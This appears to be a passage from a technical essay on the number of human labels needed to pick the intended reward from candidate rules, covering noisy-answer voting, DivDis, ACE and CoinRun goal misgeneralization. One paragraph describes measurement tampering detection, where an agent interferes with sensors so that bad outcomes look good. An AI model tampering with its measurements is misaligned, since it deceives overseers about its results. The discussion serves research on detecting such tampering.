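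### Why finding the best strategy is hard, and when that matters

Almost certainly, no efficient program can always find the best strategy, or even always come closer to it than the greedy rule does. Price and Zhou prove that guaranteeing a strategy within a factor c log K of the best, for some constant c > 0, is NP-hard, even if one candidate is exactly right and every answer is correct. An efficient program for this task would also yield efficient programs for many problems that computer scientists believe have none.

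The proof translates set cover, a known hard problem, into a list of candidates. In set cover, the task is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Price and Zhou create a candidate h_u for each element u and add a candidate h₀ that labels every case "no". They also create a case for each set, which h_u labels "yes" exactly when u is in the set. If h₀ is right, the person always answers "no", and each answer rules out the candidates for the elements in that set. The learner can therefore be sure of h₀ only once the sets it has asked about contain every element.

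A cover can also be translated back into questions. Given a smallest cover, a learner can ask about each set in it until it gets a yes. It can then identify the element using further cases that give each element's position in that set in binary. This takes few more questions than there are sets in the cover, so a program that found nearly optimal questions would also find nearly optimal covers, and Dinur and Steurer had already proved that finding such covers is NP-hard.

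Price and Zhou believed that their result was new, but five years earlier Bshouty, writing about decision trees, had drawn much the same conclusion from Dinur and Steurer's theorem. A decision tree is a diagram of a questioning strategy, with a question at each fork, and its height is the worst-case number of questions. Work on minimizing this height goes back at least to Nogueira and Laber's *On the hardness of the minimum height decision tree problem* (2004).

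None of this matters much for a short list, because a program can work out the best strategy exactly. Let f(S) be the number of questions that the best strategy needs in the worst case when the surviving set is S. Then f(S) = 0 if S contains one candidate, and otherwise

f(S) = 1 + min over x of max{f(S_yes), f(S_no)}

where S_yes and S_no are the survivors that say yes and no to case x, and x ranges over the cases on which the survivors disagree. The program starts with the smallest sets and works up, storing each value so that it never computes one twice. This is dynamic programming. Eight candidates have only 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and a case can split eight candidates into two groups in at most 127 ways, so the whole computation takes fewer than 33,000 steps. Sixteen candidates have 65,536 subsets, which is still easy. A thousand candidates have a number of subsets that runs to 302 digits,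 and that is where the greedy rule is needed.

Replacing the maximum with a weighted average in the same computation gives the strategy with the fewest questions on average. Replacing the 1 with the time needed to build and judge x accounts for cases that take longer. Computing both the average and the worst case is useful because, as *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (2013) points out, the strategy that is best on average can have a much larger worst case than necessary. For long lists, the same paper gives an algorithm that keeps both values within a factor on the order of log K of the best possible.

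With five candidates or fewer, even this computation is unnecessary, because the greedy rule has the lowest possible worst-case count. With four candidates, if some case splits them two and two, the greedy rule selects it and needs two questions, which is the minimum. Otherwise, every first question may leave three candidates, which need two more questions in the worst case, so no strategy can guarantee fewer than three in total. A similar argument works for five.

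### What matters more than the strategy

The difference between log₂ K and K − 1 is about 989 questions for 1,000 candidates, but only four for eight candidates and one for four. With a list that short, someone could ask the questions in almost any sensible order and need only a few extra labels. A list that omits the right reward, a wrong answer, or a pool that doesn't separate two important candidates would do much more harm.

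Perfect halving also prevents the learner from detecting the first two of these problems. Two questions have four possible pairs of answers, and each pair matches a different one of the four rules, so one rule always fits the answers. Suppose the person wants the coin only when no monster is harmed, and the "coin only" level they see happens to have no monsters in it. They answer yes and then no, and the learner is left with "coin". If they misread the second question and answer yes, the learner is left with "either".

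Most patterns of 15 answers fit none of the candidates in the list of exceptions. For example, a person who wants two exceptions, for ice and for darkness, would say no on both levels, contradicting every candidate. But a learner that assumes one candidate is right stops at the first no, before the person labels the second level.

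## The count when some answers are wrong at random

People sometimes misread questions or click the wrong button. Suppose one of the K candidates is still exactly right, but each answer is wrong with probability q, which is below one half, independently of the others. If q is 0.2, a person answers both questions about the four rules correctly only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so a learner that asks each question once picks the wrong rule 36% of the time. For the list of 16 distances, which takes four questions, it picks the wrong distance 59% of the time.

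### One false answer removes the right candidate

Strict elimination deletes every candidate that contradicts an answer, so a false answer permanently deletes the right candidate. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this as Lemma 5.1. The paper's method learns a reward from comparisons of robot movements, starting with every reward that a given neural network can represent. In each round, it asks about ten pairs of movements on which the surviving rewards disagree, then keeps only the rewards that match all ten answers, so one false answer among the ten is enough to remove the right reward.

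Asking more questions raises the chance that at least one answer is wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability q = 0.2, ten answers are all correct only 11% of the time. Even at q = 0.01, 500 answers are all correct less than 1% of the time.

### Asking again and taking the majority

The simplest repair is to ask each question n times and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least half the answers are false, although on average only a share q of them are. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

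P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(½ − q)²) = exp(−n(1 − 2q)²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of answers that is enough for one question:

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2q)²

The quantity 1 − 2q is the chance of a correct answer minus the chance of a wrong one. Halving it quadruples the count. Raising confidence takes fewer extra answers. At q = 0.2, making δ ten times smaller adds about 13.

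Suppose the learner should pick a wrong rule from the four at most 1% of the time. It has two questions to settle, so each can have a failure probability of 0.005. The formula gives 2 ln(200)/0.36 = 29.4, so the learner needs 30 answers per question, or 60 in all. Nowak analyses the same procedure with a bound twice as loose, which would require 59 answers per question.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of answers needed. An exact binomial calculation shows that the majority of 15 answers is wrong only 0.42% of the time at q = 0.2, so 30 answers in all are enough. The learner can also stop as soon as eight answers agree, because the remaining ones can't change the majority. That takes about ten answers per question on average.

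### Stopping at a lead

A better rule is to stop when one side has a large enough lead, meaning its number of answers minus the other side's. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) correct a language model's mistakes this way, sampling answers until one is k votes ahead. They link the rule to the sequential probability ratio test, a classic statistical procedure for collecting data until the evidence reaches a chosen strength.

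The lead is the right thing to watch because of Bayes' rule. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that yes is correct by (1 − q)/q, and each "no" divides them by the same factor. At q = 0.2 the factor is 4. Ten yeses and six noes therefore give odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1, exactly the same as four yeses and no noes. If the learner stops at a lead of k, the leading answer is correct with probability

P = 1 / [1 + (q/(1 − q))ᵏ]

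A lead of three would be wrong once in 65 questions, which is too often. A lead of four is wrong once in 257, or 0.39% of the time, so the chance of an error over two questions is 0.78%, within the 1% allowed.

The average number of answers follows from the speed at which the lead grows. Each answer moves the lead towards the correct side by 1 − 2q on average. The lead ends at k with probability P and at −k otherwise, so its average final value is k(2P − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

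average number of answers = k(2P − 1) / (1 − 2q)

For k = 4 and q = 0.2, this gives 4 × 0.992/0.6 = 6.6 answers per question, or about 13 for both questions. The fixed rule needed 60, or 30 with the exact calculation.

The table shows both rules for other error rates, with a failure probability of at most 0.005 per question. The fixed counts come from the Hoeffding formula.

| Answer error rate (q) | Fixed number of answers | Lead needed | Average answers when stopping at the lead |
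|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 7 | 17.4 |
| 0.4 | 265 | 14 | 69.5 |

These are averages, so a budget has to allow for questions that take longer. At q = 0.2, about 41% of questions end after four answers, but about 3% take more than 14. The learner also has to know roughly how reliable the person is. If it assumes an error rate of 0.2 but the real rate is 0.3, a lead of four gives the wrong answer on 3.3% of questions, and the learner picks the wrong rule about 6% of the time.

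### Weights instead of deletions

Voting settles one question before moving on to the next, whereas Nowak's second method updates a weight for every candidate after each answer and never deletes any. The learner multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 − β if the candidate predicted the answer and by β if it didn't, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here β is the learner's allowance for error, and Nowak's guarantees require it to be at least as large as the true error rate. With β = 0, the method becomes strict elimination.

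The next table tracks the four rules with β = 0.2. The person says that "coin only" deserves reward and "end only" doesn't, then contradicts the first answer when the learner asks about "coin only" again.

| Candidate | Start | "Coin only": yes | "End only": no | "Coin only" again: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| end | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| both | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
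| either | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

After two answers, "coin" has a weight of 0.64, which is the probability that both answers were correct. The third answer gives "coin" and "both" equal weight, and further answers about "coin only" can make their weights differ again. Strict elimination would have ruled out every candidate by the third answer.

The learner chooses its next question by the greedy rule, using the current weights. With the four rules, it asks whichever question has the smaller lead. Stopping when one rule's weight reaches 0.99 requires a lead of at least four on each question, so the learner still asks 13 questions on average, counting repeats.

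In theory, weighting has an advantage on long lists. Repetition has to get every question right, so each extra question reduces the failure probability that any one of them can have. This makes the total grow like log K × log(log K/δ) when halving works well. Nowak proves that a slightly randomized version of weighting needs only on the order of log(K/δ) answers, and he conjectures that repetition can't match this. His guarantee is that after n answers the heaviest candidate is wrong with probability at most Ke^(−λn), where

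λ = min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4} × [1 − β(1 − q)/(1 − β) − q(1 − β)/β]

and c* is the coherence parameter from the analysis of error-free answers.

For the ordered list of distances, c* is 0. At q = 0.2, the best choice of β is 1/3, which makes λ equal to 0.05. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee for weighting requires 148 answers for 16 candidates and 231 for 1,000. A binary search that repeats each question a fixed number of times takes 136 and 390 answers, respectively. Repeating each question only until one answer leads by five votes takes about 33 and 83 on average. Weighting therefore has a better guarantee than fixed repetition only on the long list, and stopping at a lead has a lower average than either of those counts on both lists. Weighting may do better in practice than its guarantee, which doesn't cover the four rules because it requires the list to be 1-neighbourly. For a handful of candidates,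 there is little reason to use anything more elaborate than a lead in votes.

### Keeping candidates that miss a few answers

Xie and colleagues fix strict elimination differently. They assume that at most a share γ of the answers in each batch is false. Their conservative cut keeps every reward that matches at least (1 − γ)n of the batch's n answers, rounded down. The right reward always passes (their Lemma 5.2) because it contradicts only the false answers, so the learner doesn't need to identify which answers are false.

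Suppose a person answers each of the two questions about the four rules five times, and at most two of the ten answers are wrong. The right rule matches at least eight answers. Every other rule is wrong about at least one question, and at least three of the five answers to that question are correct. Those answers contradict the rule, so the cut removes it. Ten answers are therefore enough to identify the right rule with certainty.

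That certainty depends on the cap on the number of false answers, which is a different assumption from an error rate. If each answer is false independently with probability 0.2, a batch of ten contains more than two false answers 32% of the time, and the cut then deletes the right rule. With three false answers to the same question, only a wrong rule survives. With two false answers to one question and one to the other, no rule survives, so the learner can at least tell that the cap was too low.

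The method also assumes that the true reward is in the starting space. Xie and colleagues start with every possible setting of the network, which satisfies this assumption only if some setting reproduces what the person wants. With a short list of candidates, the starting space is the list, so the true reward must be one of the candidates.

Their bound on the number of questions has a further limitation: they prove it only for answers that are all correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward mispredicts at most a share ε of comparisons after a number of answers on the order of

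ζ [d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)] log(1/ε)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how widely candidates close to the right one disagree. It is calculated from the candidates that differ from the right one on at most a share ρ of cases. ζ is the share of cases on which any of them disagree, divided by ρ, for the ρ that makes the result largest. For the plain coin rule with 15 equally common exceptions, each exception differs from the rule on one case in 15, but on every case at least one exception differs from it, so ζ is 15. For "coin" among the four rules, with "coin only" in 5% of levels and "end only" in 3%, ζ is 1.6. Xie and colleagues don't give a corresponding bound for the conservative cut, but they expect a larger γ to require more questions, since each cut removes less.

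Their experiments used a program in place of a person. It ranked pairs of movements by a known reward, and the researchers flipped a random selection of its answers in each batch. The baseline fitted three neural networks to a standard probability model of human choice, in the style of PEBBLE, an earlier method. The table gives average scores under the true reward over five runs; higher is better.

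| Task | Planning with the true reward | Baseline, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

Batch cutting lost between 9% and 21% of its score when 30% of the answers were false, while the baseline lost between 35% and 70%. Part of the difference may come from batch cutting's use of 16 networks. A separate test on the walking task gives more direct evidence for the conservative cut. With 20% false answers, performance dropped significantly when γ was zero, but raising γ from 20% to 30% made little difference.

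The main results still overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers set γ to the true share of false answers, which nobody would know. They also used many more labels than choosing from a short list would need. For the walking task, they used 800 comparisons when no answers were false and 1,200 when 20% were false.

The same laboratory later applied the conservative cut directly to a robot's policy, without first learning a reward. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) permanently reversed some of the preference labels, so asking again would not have corrected them. In one task, a robot arm could pass obstacles on either side, and the labels favoured the left. The original policy went left successfully 20% of the time. Training raised this to 88% with correct labels, 86% with 20% of them reversed and 84% with 30% reversed. For the two noisy runs, they set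 γ to 0.3 and 0.4, a little above the true shares of reversed labels. One competing method, CPO, also withstood the reversed labels, but its success rate stayed between 69% and 71% throughout. The gains were smaller in a block-stacking task, where use of the preferred order rose from 26% to 52% with correct labels and to 41% with 30% reversed.

### Labels on randomly drawn cases

Suppose the learner doesn't choose its questions at all. It draws m cases at random, has a person label them, and picks the candidate that matches the most labels. Lee and colleagues give a count for this in Proposition 1 of their work on DivDis. Let Δ be the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best candidates, measured against the labels that the person gives. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate of one candidate's error rate is off by more than Δ/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). Adding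 this up over K candidates limits the chance that any estimate is that far off to 2K exp(−mΔ²/2). If none is, the best candidate still has the lowest estimated error. (The published proof calls the failure event a superset of the event that some estimate is far off. It is a subset, and the bound holds.) Setting the limit equal to δ gives

m = 2(ln 2K − ln δ) / Δ²

With δ = 0.05, this comes to 36 labels for two candidates with a gap of 0.5, and 1,154 for eight candidates with a gap of 0.1. Almost all of the increase comes from the smaller gap, which multiplies the count by 25. Going from two candidates to eight adds about a third.

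The count is sufficient, but far fewer labels are often enough. If one of two candidates is right, they disagree on half of all cases and the person makes no mistakes, the gap between them is 0.5 and the proposition gives a count of 36. But a single label on a case where they disagree settles the choice, and five random cases include at least one such case 97% of the time.

With two candidates, one of them right, the gap has a simple form. On the agreement region, both candidates contradict the person's label with probability q. On the disagreement region, which makes up a share p of all cases, the right candidate contradicts it with probability q and the wrong one with probability 1 − q. The error rates are therefore q and (1 − p)q + p(1 − q), and subtracting gives

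Δ = p(1 − 2q)

"Coin" and "either" disagree only on the "end only" levels, which are 3% of the total. With q = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the proposition gives nearly 37,000 random labels. If the learner draws only from the disagreement region, p becomes 1, the gap becomes 1 − 2q = 0.6, and the same formula gives 34 labels, however small that region is. Nowak's lemma for this situation lowers the number to 26, the same as the fixed-size count for a single yes-or-no question.

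However, the comparison with 37,000 exaggerates how much choosing the cases reduces the number of labels. The proposition's count is for estimating each candidate's error rate separately, so it has to allow for chance variation in the labels on the agreement region. But those labels can't favour one candidate over the other. The learner needs only 26 labels from the disagreement region, and collecting them at random takes about 26/0.03, or 870, draws. The reduction is therefore a factor of about 1/p, or 33 here, rather than the 1/p² implied by the formula.

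### Repeated answers from one person

The counts for repeated questions assume that every repeat has an independent chance of being wrong, as Nowak states. Asking one person the same question again doesn't meet that assumption, because the person may remember the first answer and repeat it, or misread the picture in the same way.

Suppose an error rate of 20% includes a 5% chance that the person has misunderstood the question and will answer it wrongly every time. Repeating the question then cannot reduce the chance of failure on it below 5%. If the second question independently carries the same risk, the learner picks the wrong one of the four rules at least 9.75% of the time, however many answers it collects. The sequential test cannot detect this problem, because four identical wrong answers end it as quickly as four correct ones.

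Errors can be correlated even across repeated votes from a language model that, unlike a person, has no memory of its earlier votes. Meyerson and colleagues used voting on every move of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Accepting an answer once it led by three votes produced a perfect solution. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two runs of the model were never wrong on the same move. Over the whole puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict when the researchers accepted very long responses, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong or badly formatted responses reduced these shared errors.

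Asking different people, or showing a different level of the same kind each time, makes the answers closer to independent. It doesn't help if everybody shares the same misunderstanding, or if unfamiliar cases make errors more likely. The conservative cut can allow for permanent errors, since it limits only their number, but it then needs several different questions that separate the same candidates. The toy pool has only one kind of case for each distinction. If the learner allows for one false answer out of two, three rules ("coin", "both" and "either") remain even after a person who wants the coin answers both questions correctly.

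## Label counts reported in experiments

The counts so far are for candidates that are exact rules, already written down. In experiments, a neural network has to learn the candidates first, so there must be enough labels to identify the best one even though it makes mistakes. Most of the experiments below use two candidates, and the labels usually come from a dataset or another program instead of a person.

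### How DivDis trains heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues give DivDis one neural network with several final layers, called heads. The heads share the rest of the network, and each head is one candidate. Training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

The first penalizes each head fᵢ for wrong answers on the labeled training examples. The second uses unlabelled cases from the new situation. It penalizes each pair of heads for mutual information, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

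L_MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the share of unlabelled cases on which one head predicts a and the other predicts b, and the sum covers all pairs of predictions.

If two heads each predict yes half the time, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69, when they always agree or always disagree. It falls to zero when they agree on exactly half of the cases. Lee and colleagues wanted to penalise constant disagreement too, because a head that reverses another head's answers relies on the same feature and adds nothing to the list. The drawback is that the method favours pools in which the true features disagree about half the time.

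A head that always outputs yes would also avoid the second penalty, because a constant output gives no information about any other head's output. The third penalty discourages this by keeping each head's mix of outputs close to a chosen mix, such as the one in the training labels.

On a toy problem with points on a plane, both heads first learned much the same rule. Their rules began to differ only after about 100 training steps.

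### One label for two heads

The MNIST-CIFAR task pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In the training images, a zero always appears with a car and a one always appears with a truck. The new images mix these pairings, and the correct label depends on the vehicle. DivDis used labels for the images on which its two heads differed most, and kept the head that matched more of them. One label was enough to find the better head this way, while 32 were enough when the images were drawn at random. All the labels came from the dataset.

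If the candidates were exact rules, one label on an image where they disagree would always identify the right one. It is more surprising that one label was enough here, because the vehicle head was often wrong. Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of just over 75% on this task, and a head that uses only the digit should get 50%. If the two heads make mistakes independently, the vehicle head is right on only about 75% of the images where they disagree, so one label on a random image from that set would pick the wrong head about a quarter of the time. DivDis probably avoided this by choosing images on which both heads were very confident, since confident predictions tend to be more accurate.

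The same assumptions fit the result for random images. By this calculation, 32 labels on random images are enough to identify the better head about 98% of the time, whereas the general bound in Lee and colleagues' Proposition 1 would require 141 labels to reach 95%.

They also show a way to choose without labeling any new image, using Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction. On a training image for which both heads predicted the same label, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Somebody who knows that the vehicle matters can choose from these highlights alone, even though more labels on training images can't separate the heads. This is easy when the two features are side by side, and could be much harder when they overlap.

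### Four labels against 128

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 to make Waterbirds-CC, in which the background predicts the training label perfectly. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

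DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy with 16 labels from the dataset, and standard training reached 7.0%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the standard network was evidently relying on the background. Standard training also never saw the new images, even unlabeled, so the gap isn't all due to the 16 labels.

A comparison with an ordinary ensemble separates the two effects better. Two independently trained networks got 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this to only 36.0%. Labels helped DivDis because its training had already produced a good candidate to choose.

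Lee and colleagues also gave the same number of labels to two other methods. One added the labeled images to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. DivDis did better with four labels than either method did with 128, even though their images were selected using knowledge of the backgrounds, from the rare combinations in one case and from a balanced mix in the other. But DivDis also had a pool of unlabeled new images that neither method used, so the result shows that such a pool can replace many labels.

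The table gives worst-group accuracy on similar tasks. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Best earlier method" means the better of JTT and Group DRO, two methods designed to resist misleading correlations. DivDis used two heads and 16 labels throughout.

| What the label means | What else predicts it in training | Standard training | Best earlier method | DivDis |
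|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse than standard training on wavy hair. Lee and colleagues found that 16 labels were enough to identify the better of two heads, so DivDis probably did worse because neither head was very good.

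The gain was also much smaller when the misleading feature arose naturally. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. For patients without one, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. The researchers had balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which was possible only because they already knew that drains were the problem.

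All these counts are for two heads. With two exact candidates, one label is both the minimum and the maximum, so the experiments can't show how the count grows with more candidates. Lee and colleagues trained four heads on images with four features, but they scored the best head for each feature without counting the labels needed to find it.

### Follow-up studies

Benoit and colleagues tried longer lists on related tasks and saw no meaningful improvement beyond two hypotheses. They found that using the second-best network architecture and pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Because they assumed a perfect choice from each list, they didn't measure how many labels choosing would take.

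In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) compared DivDis, D-BAT and ACE on six datasets of images and text. They varied the share of new cases on which the two concepts disagree. This share, which they call the mix rate, corresponds to p, the size of the disagreement region. They used the test labels to match each head to a concept. According to the paper, a small number of labels can select the right head, but the comparison doesn't measure how many.

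ACE gets its heads to disagree in a different way from DivDis. The user sets a lower limit on the mix rate, for instance 10%. In a batch of 100 unlabelled cases, ACE finds the five most likely to get a no from the first head and a yes from the second. It trains the heads as if those were the correct answers, then does the same in the other direction. The heads are free to agree on the other 90 cases.

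This makes a difference when disagreement is rare. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as Benoit and colleagues had also found. With its limit set to 10%, ACE did better than both at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With the limit at 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. The toy version of CoinRun has a disagreement region of only 8%, far from the conditions that suit DivDis. Someone facing a new problem wouldn't know the mix rate, and Daniels and colleagues describe their procedure for estimating it as somewhat ad hoc.

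One application of ACE needs no label to choose between the heads, because the way they can disagree is known in advance. In measurement tampering detection, a classifier has to distinguish outcomes that are really good from those that only look good because an agent has interfered with the sensors. The training labels fit both "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome". In the benchmark, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two readings disagree only when the outcome is bad but the sensors report a good one. The right head is therefore the one that classifies the disputed cases as bad. ACE came within 1% of the best method's score on one dataset and fell short of it on the other.

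### One bit in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to the reward itself. ACE produced two candidates, "end" and "coin", from the training record and a pool of 50 levels, which supplied up to 2,500 time steps with no reward information.

A prudent version of the agent maximized the average of the two rewards. Another version trained on only the coin reward for 100,000 time steps in the new levels. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

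| Agent | Answers about the new levels | Got the coin | Margin over the right-moving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving policy | 0 | 55.50% | none |
| Standard agent | 0 | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 0 | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with the coin reward | 1 | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The prudent agent's margin is 2.7 times the standard agent's, and the informed agent's is about 4.5 times the standard agent's. These ratios are large partly because the standard agent's margin is so small. Prudent ACE gained 6.3 percentage points over the standard agent, and the answer added another 6.3, so half of the improvement came from having both candidates, before anyone had chosen between them.

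Even with the right reward, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. It may have had limited skill at the game, or the learned coin reward may have had errors. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on the true reward would do in the new levels, which would help to distinguish these two causes.

The one answer was also hypothetical, since Armstrong and colleagues describe the choice between two images but report no test in which people saw them. The choice looks easy for anyone who knows the goal, but the experiment measures only the value of a correct answer and doesn't test how often people would give it.

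The news article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that ACE needed 50 examples to learn the correct objective, and that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. The 50 examples are the unlabelled levels, so they don't count as labels. Kahn also described ACE as testing which objective better accounts for the new data. But levels without reward information can't show which objective people meant, and in the paper, choosing between the objectives requires the extra bit.

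The 2023 paper described ACE as a proprietary algorithm and gave its inputs and outputs but not its procedure, so other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues later published the loss function for image and text classifiers, but not for the CoinRun agent.

### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help whenever it is unsure what to do, without any list of candidates. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next move.

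The first agent asked for help when its move probabilities showed enough uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of this uncertainty on 1,000 levels. All five did better than never asking, with no significant difference among them. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, which was the change from training. Asking at random, at the same overall rate, worked significantly better, probably because more of the help arrived before the agent had gone wrong.

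Uncertainty about the next move is a different thing from disagreement about the reward. A common measure of the former is the entropy of the agent's policy π:

H = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

Suppose an agent has learned to go right and asks for a label only when its policy has high entropy. It meets a coin on a ledge, and its policy is 98% "move right" and 2% "jump". The entropy is only 0.14 bits, so the agent doesn't ask, even though the correct action depends on whether the goal is to get the coin or reach the end. Later it meets a monster that it could either jump over or wait for, and its policy is split evenly between the two. The entropy is 1 bit, so the agent asks, but the answer is the same for both goals. Entropy therefore doesn't reveal whether an agent is confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

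Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unusual observations directly, using a model that scores how far an observation is from those seen in training. This worked better than measuring uncertainty about moves, but only about as well as asking at random, even when the model used the agent's internal representation of the screen.

Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask, to find out how much room for improvement was left. Both did far better than any of the other methods, including asking at random. The program that was given the raw screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that was given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues take this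 as a sign that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. A list of candidate rewards built on the same representation would probably leave out the coin too, and then no number of labels would reveal a candidate that depends on it.

The mentor's answers are also hard to compare with label counts. Each answer supplies one move, and the agent doesn't learn from it. If the agent asks at 10% of time steps and a level lasts the full 1,000 steps, that level takes 100 answers, and the next could take another 100. By contrast, a label that rules out "end" does so for every later level. The agent's late questions would have helped choose a reward, because an agent standing at the wall without the coin has produced an "end only" outcome, one of the two informative cases for the four rules.

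### Answers from people

The number of labels DivDis needs would change if a person supplied them instead of the dataset, even with the same two heads. If the better head is right about every labeled image and the person is wrong 20% of the time, relying on one label gives a 20% chance of choosing the worse head. With 16 labels on different images, that chance falls to about 0.4% if the person's mistakes are independent. So 16 labels are more than DivDis needs when they come from the dataset, but would be a sensible allowance for human error.

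Some related work uses human answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* tested its questions on people but did not count the answers needed to choose from a fixed list. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) used feedback to stop classifiers from relying on misleading features. In some experiments, a person compared an original image with an altered copy and decided whether to add the copy to the training data or discard it. In most experiments, a neural network trained on data without the misleading correlation made these decisions instead. The paper also tested random decisions, to check that any improvement came from the feedback and not just from the extra images.

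## What goes wrong when no candidate is right

The counts for exact candidates all assumed that one candidate was right. If the right rule is missing from the list, a learner can get truthful answers to all its questions and still be left with a candidate that is badly wrong.

### Two questions that never expose a bad list

With the halving strategy, two questions about the four rules always leave exactly one rule, whatever the person wants. The same is true of any list of 2ᵐ candidates that a learner halves with m questions. Every pattern of answers matches a candidate, so the answers can never rule out all the candidates.

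We can add a third feature to the toy example, whether the character harmed a monster. The character never harmed one in training, so the record shows only two of the eight possible outcomes. Suppose the person wants the coin, but only if no monster is harmed.

| Coin touched | End reached | Monster harmed | coin | end | both | either | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no (in the record) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
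| no | no | no (in the record) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the character gets the coin, reaches the end and harms a monster on the way, all four rules reward the outcome, but the person would not. A learner that requests labels only where the rules disagree will never request one for this outcome.

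Asking about "coin only" levels doesn't clearly reveal the problem either. "Coin" survives if the learner shows a level with no harmed monster, and "both" survives if the level has one. A learner that asks about several "coin only" levels will get conflicting answers, but it may attribute them to carelessness. If a tenth of those levels include a harmed monster, the person says yes 90% of the time, just like someone who wants the coin and answers wrongly 10% of the time.

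Suppose that the character gets the coin and reaches the end in 90% of the new levels, gets only the coin in 5%, only reaches the end in 3% and does neither in 2%, and that it harms a monster in a tenth of each group. "Coin" is then the best rule on the list, with an error rate of 9.5%, compared with 12.5% for "either", 13.5% for "both" and 16.5% for "end". Nine of the 9.5 percentage points of error for "coin" come from the agreement region, where every other rule makes the same mistake.

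### The questions that a short list skips

If the right rule could be any function of n yes-or-no features, the learner needs a human label for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 outcomes missing from the training record, or 1,022 labels for ten features.

The four-rule list needs two questions however many features the levels have. If they have ten, whoever wrote the list has in effect answered the other 1,020 questions by assuming that eight features don't matter. That assumption may be sensible, but the person's two answers don't test it.

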